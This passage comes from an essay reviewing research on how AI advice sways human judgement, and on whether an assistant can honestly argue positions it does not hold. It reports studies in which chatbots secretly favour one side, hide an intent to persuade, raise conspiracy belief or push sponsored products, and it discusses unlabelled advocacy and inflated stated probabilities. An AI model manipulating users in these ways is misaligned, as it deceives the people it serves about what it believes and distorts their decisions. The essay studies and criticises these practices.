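| 10 days | 0.50 | 25 days | 1.5 days too far | 7.4 days |
| 20 days | 0.20 | 22 days | 4.5 days too far | 13.5 days |

The manager behaves the same way in all three rows, but this is excessive caution in the first row and anchoring in the other two. The manager does worse with the AI than alone only in the last row. If the manager's and the AI's errors are correlated, perhaps because both estimates come from the same status report, the more accurate estimate should get even more weight than the formula gives it. With a correlation of 0.5 in the first row, the manager should adopt the AI's figure outright.

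A manager who weighed advice well would therefore give less weight to a less accurate AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do this. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The fifth discussion tested how far people still followed it.

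When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, they followed the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, but the difference wasn't reliable. Participants' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

Collins's defence also applies to these participants. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got 47% right, barely different from guessing, so listening to an AI was reasonable for someone who didn't know it was always wrong. But the AI's influence can still be harmful, because a user can reason sensibly from what they know and give an AI far more weight than its accuracy warrants.

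The AI's arguments influenced people as well as its position. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation was substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint such as "The correct answer is: A". The hint is closer than a conversation to the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. Much of an AI's influence in conversation must therefore come from something other than simple anchoring.

### Opinions nobody asked for

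An AI can influence people without announcing a position. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to favour one side. It ran on GPT-3, which is now very old.

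People with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts. Convenience explains part of this effect, which was larger among those who finished quickly. But their views seem to have changed too. In a later survey, 45% of people whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Even among people whose own view probably conflicted with the suggestions, only 30% said the suggestions were unbalanced.

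People's posts favored the assistant's position from the first sentence. If the assistant had worked by convincing them with arguments, its influence should have grown as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. Selective recall could also have contributed, because each suggestion showed them one side's reasons just as they were looking for something to say.

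For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants weren't told which version they had. They asked for the chatbot's opinion in only about 6% of conversations on these topics, but the partisan versions still shifted people's views in most comparisons where there was room for a shift.

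In a second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They made a first allocation, got the chatbot's feedback and then made a final allocation. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

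About 54% of people with a partisan chatbot recognised that it was biased, but they moved about as far as those who didn't. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from recognising the bias. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in one of the analyses of opinions, and perhaps in two of the budget decisions. This is weak evidence that knowledge protects people, because participants rated their own knowledge and may have differed in other ways.

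A larger study gives some support to the idea that experience helps. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Frequent users of AI changed their views less than others, while people who trusted AI changed theirs more. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were best at resisting persuasion. None of these studies included training in how to resist, so they can't show that training would work.

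These shifts may be rational, since the chatbots gave reasons, and a person who hears new reasons for one side should move somewhat towards it. But the researchers had assigned the sides at random, so the reasons were a biased selection. Someone who knew that would discount them, and a label could help people do this.

### Does a label undo the pull?

The label has to give people information they don't already have. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Everyone used the same chatbot, but some saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated. Others also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to persuade with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade.

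| What people saw | Average rise in support for the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The simple label probably made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Those who saw the instructions reported arguing back more in their heads and liked the chatbot less, but they didn't leave the conversation sooner. The remaining 6.3 points aren't necessarily anchoring, since some of the chatbot's facts may have been good reasons for people to change their minds. For the same reason, we can't tell whether the people who moved less ended up with better-supported views.

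This is close to a test of labelled devil's advocacy, but the instructions also revealed a campaign and an attempt at concealment. Both would make people warier than hearing "Let me argue the other side" from an assistant they had asked for objections. No study seems to have compared the same AI argument with and without a statement that it is role-play. In Nemeth's experiments with human dissenters, that kind of label mostly led people to defend the view they already had.

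A label had much less effect on shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were designated as sponsored. When a chatbot was told to promote those books, 61.2% of people picked one, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search page. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book lowered the figure only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

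Perhaps the shoppers saw little reason to resist, since a sponsored book can be as enjoyable as any other, whereas a campaign's chatbot is meant to change what someone believes. The "sponsored" label also gave less information. It reveals that someone is paying, while the campaign chatbot's instructions also described how it would try to persuade.

### Does a later correction?

Older research gives reasons for pessimism. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and told them, at random, that they had done well or badly. The researchers then explained that the scores were invented. People given good scores still rated their ability higher than those given bad scores did. Presumably they had already thought of reasons for their success or failure, and still believed those reasons after learning the scores were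 fake. When the researchers also explained how such impressions persist, people generally gave up their false beliefs about themselves.

People can similarly keep relying on information after it has been retracted. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises decades of research on this "continued influence effect" and notes that people need another explanation to replace the one they have lost. In a well-known example, people read that a warehouse fire began near a cupboard of paint and gas cylinders, and later that the cupboard was empty. Many still mention the paint when asked about the smoke. They do so less if they also learn of another cause, such as arson.

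By that standard, the corrections in Costello and colleagues' study worked surprisingly well. In its first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points, from about 55 out of 100. Participants then learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

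The AI's first argument may still have had some effect after the correction. People who had only heard the AI argue against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about twice the drop among those who had first heard it argue in favor. The two conversations weren't identical, so the gap could instead reflect a weaker rebuttal in the correction. The researchers also measured belief right after the correction, when people would remember it best.

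A user whose assistant merely adds "I was playing a role" would get much less than these participants did, because that sentence withdraws the assistant's support for the claim without rebutting any of the arguments. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that disclosure alone may do little. After learning which books the chatbot had been promoting, people could swap their book for a dollar. The share choosing to keep it fell by only about 5 percentage points, although people who liked their book had no reason to give it up.

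Correcting a careful advocate may be even harder, because it may have said nothing false. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate information, it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, partly by presenting true facts without their context. A correction would have to supply the missing context, such as the two slips in testing.

### Does it help to answer first?

Recording their own answer first doesn't stop people from changing it after they see the AI's. Jones and colleagues' participants answered every question and rated their confidence before they used the AI. Without feedback, a consistently wrong AI still persuaded them about half the time. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI with a built-in bias. They changed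 their answer in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

Neither result shows how far people would have moved without a first answer. Committing to an answer first could make people think before the AI's position affects what comes to mind, but it could also give them a position to defend. Jakesch and colleagues chose not to ask for people's views before the writing task because they worried people would then stick to those views.

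If answering first makes people give the AI less weight, whether that helps depends on the AI. Suppose it lowers the manager's weight on the AI from 0.65 to 0.5. With the least accurate AI in the earlier table, the manager's typical error falls from 13.5 days to 11.2. With the most accurate one, it rises from 4.8 days to 5.6. Writing down an answer has another benefit, which is that the manager can later see how far they moved and who was closer. (Designs that require a first answer also aim to make people reason more, which is a separate question from how much weight they give the AI.)

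### Does the first or the last statement weigh more?

An assistant that gives both its own estimate and a case for the other side has to put one of them first. In Costello and colleagues' study, the later conversation had the stronger effect, but in that conversation the AI also argued for the truth and told people that the earlier one had misled them. The researchers didn't reverse the order, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from being last and how much from being a correction.

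Research on human persuasion suggests that how far people anchor on the first position they hear depends on timing. In 1959 the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave people both sides of a court case. The second side had more influence when people heard it a week after the first and judged immediately, but the first had more when they heard the two back to back and judged a week later. In Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 model of belief updating, the latest evidence tends to count for more when people revise their view after each item, while the earliest often counts for more when they judge a short, simple series once at the end.

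If the same holds for AI, a user who reads an estimate and a counterargument in one reply, then decides about 1 March the following week, may give more weight to whichever came first. A user who states a new probability after every message would give more weight to the latest message. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people the same two passages from an assistant in either order and asking for their forecast immediately or a week later.

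## Can an AI provoke scrutiny without taking a position?

An assistant can make users think without taking a position, and doing so gives them less to anchor on. It can ask for the user's own answer first, delay its advice, or ask a question instead of making a claim. Several experiments found that people accept wrong advice less often with such designs, but gains in overall accuracy are rarer. The designs seem to work best when users already know enough to find a mistake and only need prompting to look for it.

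### Where cognitive forcing comes from

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to reason before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often reach a wrong diagnosis even though they know enough to find the right one. Training can warn them in advance, but forcing interrupts them while they are deciding. A checklist makes them consider possibilities they might have skipped, a "diagnostic time-out" makes them stop and reconsider before they act, and they may also have to rule out an alternative explicitly.

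Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that such interruptions improve diagnosis more than training does. They suspected that users of AI needed something similar. They thought people rarely judge each AI recommendation on its merits and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is, so an explanation meant to expose bad reasoning may make the AI look competent.

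### The first test with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing a harmless one instead.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

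- They chose an answer alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while the screen showed that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
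| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer works better than a simple delay.

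Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because forcing also made people reject some right advice. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. If the AI is right a share *p* of the time, forcing would then change accuracy by:

0.19(1 − *p*) − 0.05*p*

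This is positive only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The threshold is very uncertain, because the five-point loss could be due to chance, but it gives designers a reason to use forcing selectively. The earlier assistant hedges 30 of its 100 answers. Forcing would raise accuracy by about 7 points on those answers, half of which are wrong, and lower it by about 3 points on the rest. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to help, taking the AI's uncertainty into account.

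People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions. They also did better on questions the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system less. The researchers see a trade-off between designs that work and designs that people accept. That is plausible, but average trust and liking weren't significantly lower with forcing, and people who distrusted the AI for other reasons would also have been more willing to reject its advice.

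The benefit seemed to depend on "need for cognition", a personality trait meaning how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people in the upper half, forcing cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. However, when the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower). Cau (2025) also found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in need for cognition when they made loan predictions with an AI's help.

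### When forcing doesn't help

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people used a biased AI to help judge the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, meaning they are less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking. One likely reason is that a pause gives people no new evidence. Someone looking at a single patient can't tell, however long they think, that the AI overstates the risk for a whole group.

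Removing the recommendation may work better than making people think about it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of AI only flagged information about the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. For the 1 March launch, a recommendation would be "Move it to April" and a flag would be "Testing is behind schedule". Leaving people's decisions unchanged is useful if those decisions were already good, but would be less useful if the people were biased and the AI was right.

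Requiring extra effort from users may also add little to a simple warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. When a separate program warned people at the moment of steering, they followed the chatbot's recommendations 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people without the program. People who also had to write a reply to the warning followed the recommendations 63.0% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from either group. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit or harm from the writing. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies have found that forcing makes people defer more to automation.

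### Does it matter what the AI asks?

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on the plans that AI assistants now often write before carrying out a task. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing jobs, such as a summary of product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step. One group had to name an assumption behind at least one step, with suggested answers to choose from. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

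People who named assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who had only clicked "Proceed".

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It links naming assumptions to less accurate feedback than clicking "Proceed". It also makes the plans with errors look easier to judge than the sound ones, which is the opposite of what the raw figures show. The analysis may have predicted mistakes, which the paper then described as correct answers. If so, naming assumptions roughly halved the odds of a mistake. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is better evidence that the choice of question matters than that forcing helps.

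The interviews suggest why naming assumptions might work. One person who didn't know where to start checking went back to a step in the plan and realised that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. The "what if" question asks people to imagine a different plan, which may distract them from checking the actual one. One participant complained that it "interrupted my thought process". People found the combination of both exercises most helpful, but it didn't significantly reduce overreliance, so their ratings were again a poor guide to what worked.

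### Questions in place of claims

An AI can also turn its explanation into a question. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested a system that asked "If [reason], does it follow that [decision]?" instead of explaining why a conclusion was flawed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that people judged claims better with these questions than with ordinary explanations or no feedback. But Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, point out that the AI still chooses which link in the argument to question. If it chooses badly, it may direct the user's attention away from the real flaw.

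A more open-ended question is "Why might you be wrong?" *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes several versions, including the "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that a decision has failed and explain why. In an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, people answered factual questions, considered how their answers might be wrong and answered again. Averaging the two answers improved judgements about ten times as much as asking people to guess twice.

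For example, a manager might estimate that testing will take 20 more days. When the assistant asks why that could be wrong, without offering any new information, the manager remembers that two testers will be on holiday and raises the estimate to 30. If testing takes 27 days, the two estimates are off by 7 and 3 days, but their average is off by only 2.

Users can ask an assistant the same thing. When Hills asked ChatGPT about the "too much choice" effect, in which having more options supposedly makes people less satisfied or less likely to choose, it gave only the evidence in favour. When Hills then asked "Could you be wrong?", it brought up the controversy over whether the effect exists. Hills demonstrated this on a model that is now old and did not test it with users. Hills also chose questions on which the first answer was biased or incomplete. If an assistant can produce equally convincing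 doubts about a sound answer, asking this won't help users tell which answers to trust.

### Examining the user's own reasons

Most forcing designs make people think but don't examine their reasoning. Tian and colleagues built an AI that asks people to explain their prediction of a house price, then checks their reasons for gaps, unreliable assumptions and conflicts. It asks questions about the problems it finds and can suggest corrections. For the 1 March launch, such an assistant might say, "You expect it to be ready because the core features work. Would you still expect that if testing slipped again?"

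The system reduced overreliance compared with more conventional AI help, but it may also have increased underreliance and mental effort. Overreliance fell mainly among people who were more educated, knew more about housing or were very familiar with AI. As with provocations, the people who most needed help may have benefited least.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether having an AI ask people reflective questions adds anything beyond the questions themselves. They put 1,173 people into groups of three to discuss a contested US policy, such as live facial recognition by the police. Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with a neutral chatbot that asked about their view, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered the same kinds of questions alone in writing, and others watched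 an unrelated video.

A language model scored the group discussions for qualities such as reasoned arguments and respect for the other side. Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored higher than groups whose members had watched the video or reflected alone. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The gains were mostly in groups that disagreed at the start. Reflecting alone led to no better discussions than watching the video, and the opinions of people who did it became slightly more extreme. Perhaps they mostly rehearsed their existing reasons, which the chatbot's follow-up questions made harder to do.

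The chatbot doesn't seem to have steered people. More of those who used it changed their opinion while reflecting, but after the discussion, opinions in all three conditions had shifted by about the same amount and in the same direction. The policy questions have no agreed right answer, so better discussion doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

### Direct advice against guided reflection

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as a unit of the British government, compared a chatbot that gives advice with one that asks questions. Its *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in the UK and the US who faced scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases. One group had no AI, and another could choose to use a chatbot. The other two groups had to send a chatbot at least one message before they could answer. In one of these groups the chatbot gave direct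 advice, and in the other it was instructed to encourage reflection without giving answers.

Direct advice reduced three of the biases:

| Bias | What BIT measured | No AI | Direct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Extra people who kept an inferior meeting room because they had already paid more for it | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Extra people who switched to a less reliable taxi route after one bad trip on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |
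| Anchoring | Effect of a random number on the median estimate of daily US births | 24,000 | 2,000 |

The reflective chatbot had no significant effect on the sunk cost bias and did worse than direct advice on outcome bias. These problems have a better answer that an AI can simply explain. The chatbot made people's judgements of two trolley dilemmas more consistent, at least among those who were asked about switching the track before they were asked about pushing someone off a bridge. Consistency may be the most a neutral assistant can offer on such questions.

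Direct advice also failed when a seller of magazine subscriptions added a poor option to make an expensive one look better. The chatbot could recognise this trick and still recommend the expensive option. The trick influenced people who got the chatbot's advice, but not people without AI.

Neither chatbot detectably changed how people handled similar problems they later faced alone. Only 65% of people with the reflective chatbot finished the study attentively, compared with 70% of those given direct advice and 94% of those with no AI. Most of this loss seems to come from having to use a chatbot and wait for its replies, rather than from the reflective chatbot's questions. The loss also makes comparisons with the no-AI group less reliable, because the people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI.

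### Is friction better than advocacy?

Few experiments directly compare these methods with a devil's advocate. The closest is probably Ma and colleagues' news-sorting task, where showing the evidence without a recommendation worked better than a devil's advocate when the AI was often wrong. Otherwise we have to compare results from very different tasks.

| | Forcing | Questions | Devil's advocacy |
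|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Users do the thinking, and may have to wait | Users look for the answer themselves | The AI finds the objections and users weigh them |
| Accuracy | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted, but little overall gain | Mixed, and sometimes worse than direct advice | Can help against a weak AI's advice, but costs users many right answers when it attacks their own |
| Irritation | Seems complex, and some users may give up | Can interrupt people's thinking | Can seem repetitive, and people may not want to keep using it |
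| Risk of a false belief | Adds no claims, but leaves any wrong advice in place | Low, unless a question assumes something false | Higher, because even true facts can mislead when they are one-sided |

The last row gives the strongest reason to prefer friction. An advocate for the wrong side can talk people out of a right answer, but a 30-second wait contains no argument that could mislead them. Questions are riskier than a wait because they can suggest something false. "Have you allowed for another slip in testing?" implies that testing has slipped before, and a user may believe it even if it isn't true. In 1975 Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni showed people a film of a car accident. When they asked about "the" broken headlight instead of "a" broken headlight, more viewers reported seeing one that wasn't there.

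Irritation matters more for everyday assistants than for professional tools. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who thinks that doctors and lawyers may put up with friction when the stakes are high, but that consumers usually abandon systems that demand effort. A hospital can require its staff to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but a company that made users write down their own idea before seeing each recipe would soon lose them.

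### When a question isn't enough

Asking someone a question can bring out what they already know, but it doesn't give them new information. A manager who has never heard about the two slips in testing won't think of them when an assistant asks, "Why might it be late?" The manager may come up with a few general risks, dismiss them and feel surer than before, whereas a devil's advocate would have mentioned the slips.

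Sometimes a better question can make up for what a user doesn't know. Few people know how many babies are born in the United States each day, and asking "Are you sure?" won't help them work it out. But an assistant could ask how many people live there and how long they live. Dividing 330 million people by 80 years and 365 days gives about 11,300, which is close to the true figure of about 9,900.

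No such calculation would reveal the slips in testing, so the assistant has to mention them. It can still leave the conclusion to the manager by saying, "Testing has slipped twice. How does that change your estimate?" This gives the manager the most important counter-evidence without a one-sided case against the launch, although the assistant's choice of facts can also steer people. The assistant might do well to ask for the manager's estimate and reasons first, then supply any important evidence they left out.

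Even that isn't enough when users can't judge what the evidence means. A patient who learns that two medicines interact can't work out how dangerous the combination is by reflecting on it. They need someone to tell them and explain why.

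## Is it honest for an AI to argue what it does not believe?

An AI can honestly argue for something it doesn't believe if the user knows it is playing a role and the facts it cites are true. If the user doesn't know, they get a false idea of what the AI thinks. Several philosophers have defended researchers who argue for claims they don't believe, but the best of these defences rely on an audience that expects advocacy, and most people who ask an AI a question don't expect it.

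### Sincere and performative assertions

A sincere assertion presents a claim as what the speaker thinks. In a performative assertion, speaker and listener both understand that the speaker is not presenting the claim as their own view. An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage deceives nobody, but the same shout would be a lie if the audience took it for a real warning.

AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer the public's questions, discusses a professor who published compelling arguments for a change in tax law without endorsing it. The philosopher who replied accepts advocacy in roles such as a lawyer's, but thinks other authors have an implicit agreement with readers to say what is informative and true. Readers who discover the professor's real view no longer know how to weigh the arguments.

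Honesty therefore depends on what the listener will think the speaker believes. The table applies this to the assistant that puts the chance of a 1 March launch at 65%.

| Style | What the user will probably think the assistant believes | Is that correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated hedge | The chance is about 65% | Yes |
| Plain sincere opinion | The product will probably be ready | Yes, though the user may think the assistant is surer than it is |
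| Labelled devil's advocacy | Nothing definite until they ask | The user has no false belief to correct |
| Unlabelled devil's advocacy | The product will probably be late | No |
| Overstatement | The chance is about 90% | No |

A plain opinion can be sincere without being certain. The philosopher Zach Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), imagines someone who solves hard maths problems correctly 74% of the time and knows it. If believing something takes 75% confidence, this person never quite believes their answers, but they still give them sincerely because their own reasoning led to them. Similarly, an assistant that is 65% confident something will be ready can sincerely say "I think it will be ready", but not "I'm 90% sure", because that misstates its own estimate.

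Nizri and colleagues tested adjusting stated probabilities for how users will interpret them, for example by saying 90% to users who will treat it as 80%. This is harder to classify as honest or dishonest. Those users end up with a true belief about the estimate, but anyone who takes the figure literally ends up with a false one. A note explaining the adjustment would make it honest for everyone, but would probably also stop it from working.

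A missing label can greatly distort a user's judgement. Suppose an assistant would put the chance that a product will be ready at 65% if asked, but it is playing a role and says "It won't be ready." The user has no idea whether the product will be ready, and knows that the assistant's yes-or-no forecasts are right 80% of the time. If they take the statement as a forecast, they should put the chance of readiness at 20%. If they know the assistant is playing a role, only the facts about testing should affect their judgement, not the side it argues.

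### Can researchers argue for what they don't believe?

Philosophers disagree about nearly every major question in their field, and many of them think this should make everyone less sure of their own answers. But philosophy would suffer if people stopped defending views they were unsure of. Barnett proposes that philosophers defend whatever seems right to them when they set aside what other philosophers think.

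Barnett illustrates the benefit with a team of five people who vote on the answer to a logic problem. One member is right 90% of the time and the others 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If everyone copies the best member, the team is right 90% of the time. If each votes for their own answer, the majority is right about 93% of the time. A weaker member who hears the best one disagree should therefore still vote for their own answer, even though they now think it is probably wrong.

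Barnett doesn't extend this to every situation. In another example, 45 of 50 doctors think drug X works better, and the other five, including Holly, favour drug Y. In past disagreements the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should give patients drug X, but can reasonably study drug Y, because research benefits when people explore different possibilities.

A manager who asks whether to promise customers 1 March is more like Holly's patient than a fellow researcher. They will act on the answer, so they need the assistant's overall estimate. Barnett's distinction also suggests an honest way to add a firmer judgement: "From the test reports alone, I'd say it will be late. But the engineers know more than I do and expect to finish, so I'd put it at 65%." The manager can challenge the first judgement and still rely on the second. This wouldn't justify arguing for an assigned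 side, since Barnett doesn't count a view assigned by someone else as sincerely held in this sense.

*Rational Endorsement* (Fleisher, 2018) allows researchers to assert a theory they consider less likely than another. Fleisher's example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and Ellie agrees that this is more likely. But few people are investigating whether the moths use the colours to signal to each other, so Ellie works on that theory, defends it and sometimes asserts that it is true. Fleisher calls this attitude "endorsement", and it requires only that the theory might be true and that defending it is good for research.

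Critics objected that Ellie's assertions are insincere. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher replies that sincerity means not intending to deceive. Researchers expect their colleagues to champion theories, so when Ellie asserts one, nobody takes it as a report of what Ellie believes. Fleisher separates these "advocacy" claims from "evidential" ones, such as the results of an experiment, which readers accept on trust and the author normally has to believe. Someone who gives policy advice or designs a bridge should also rely on what they believe.

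Fleisher's standard fits labelled devil's advocacy well. After "Let me argue the other side", the user knows that "It won't be ready" is advocacy. "Testing has slipped twice" is still offered as evidence, so the label doesn't excuse the assistant for inventing it. Unlabelled advocacy fails the standard because an ordinary user expects an answer, not an argument for one side.

Even with a label, users may disagree about which claims are advocacy. In *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* (2022), the philosopher Alexandra Plakias points out that a novice may accept as evidence what an expert treats as an invitation to argue. An engineer would dispute "the schedule has no slack", while a new manager might write it down as a fact. If the manager then pastes the case against 1 March into an email without its label, colleagues may think it is the assistant's conclusion. The assistant could reduce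 this risk by putting the label in the text itself, perhaps as a heading such as "The case against 1 March, written on request".

### Is it acceptable to hide the doubts?

Plakias goes further than Fleisher, arguing in 2019 that philosophers don't have to believe what they publish or reveal that they don't. Journal reviewers usually don't know who wrote a paper, which suggests that readers can judge an argument without knowing what its author thinks. Plakias also worries that a rule requiring belief would favour overconfident authors. In the 2022 paper, an insecure young philosopher called Rayna publishes a correct argument but loses faith in it when critics reply. Such a rule would require Rayna to stay silent, and the field would lose a good argument.

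Plakias makes the case only for academic philosophy, and these reasons don't carry over well to an assistant. No editor or referee reads an assistant's reply before the user does, and people often ask an assistant because they can't judge the arguments themselves. An AI also has no career that a sincerity requirement could harm.

Işık Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, argues that authors who doubt the claims they publish usually have reasons for their doubts, and that hiding those reasons withholds evidence. Some doubts are harmless to omit, such as a general view that nobody can know anything in philosophy, but others matter a great deal. In one of Sarıhan's examples, an author who opposes torture finds a flaw in a popular argument against it. The author leaves out better arguments against torture to improve the paper's chances of publication,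 and titles it "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture".

This objection applies even more strongly to the unlabelled assistant. When it says "It won't be ready", it hides both its estimate and the finished core features, which are the main reason the estimate is as high as 65%. A labelled advocate may also leave out those features, but its user knows there is another side to ask about.

### Does arguing for a chosen side teach bad habits?

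Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, objected to devil's advocacy for a different reason in a 2008 blog post, "Against Devil's Advocacy". *Rationalizing Versus Reasoning* (2008) quotes Yudkowsky's discovery that "my mind could, if asked, invent arguments for anything". Yudkowsky came to think that real reasoning can force people to a conclusion they dislike, while fake reasoning can support whatever they choose. People who practise fake reasoning may start to treat reason as a game.

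Although Plakias defends arguing without belief, the 2022 paper cites evidence for this worry. People who have to defend a position tend to become more convinced of it and worse at noticing its flaws. A defender of devil's advocacy could reply that the advocate's own beliefs matter less in a group, where other people can reject weak objections and use good ones.

Arguing one side for one user needn't affect what a model tells the next, because models usually don't learn permanently from conversations. Training is a bigger concern, since rewarding a model for winning arguments, whichever side it was on, might well teach it to rationalise. Within a single conversation, a model's earlier arguments remain part of the text it responds to and could affect a later estimate of whether the position is true, so asking for the estimate first seems sensible.

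When an AI argues for a position it does not believe, the user's honesty may be at greater risk than the AI's. A manager who has already promised a product for 1 March can ask an assistant for the strongest argument that the product will be ready, get a fluent one in seconds and never ask for the other side. The assistant has been honest throughout, but it has helped the manager to rationalise. An argument labelled as advocacy is more likely to improve the manager's thinking if the assistant argues against the answer the manager hopes for.

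### The case for leaving out the label

The best argument for not telling users that an AI is arguing to provoke them is that disclosure may make the provocation less effective. Nemeth's experiments suggest that dissent makes people think more widely when they believe it is sincere, and revealing a campaign chatbot's instructions halved its effect on opinions. If users would benefit from a sincere opponent, a designer might reasonably want the AI to seem like one.

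Teachers sometimes argue for positions they do not believe. If everyone in a seminar supports a policy, the teacher may argue against it without revealing their own opinion, and few students would call that lying. An assistant could do the same with a user who seems too sure of a launch date, then explain afterwards why it did so.

But students in a seminar expect the teacher to try out positions, and usually nothing beyond the discussion depends on which side they find convincing. Barnett also thinks that philosophy teachers should make clear when well-qualified people disagree. A manager who asks an AI a practical question hasn't agreed to an exercise, and may delay a launch because of the reply.

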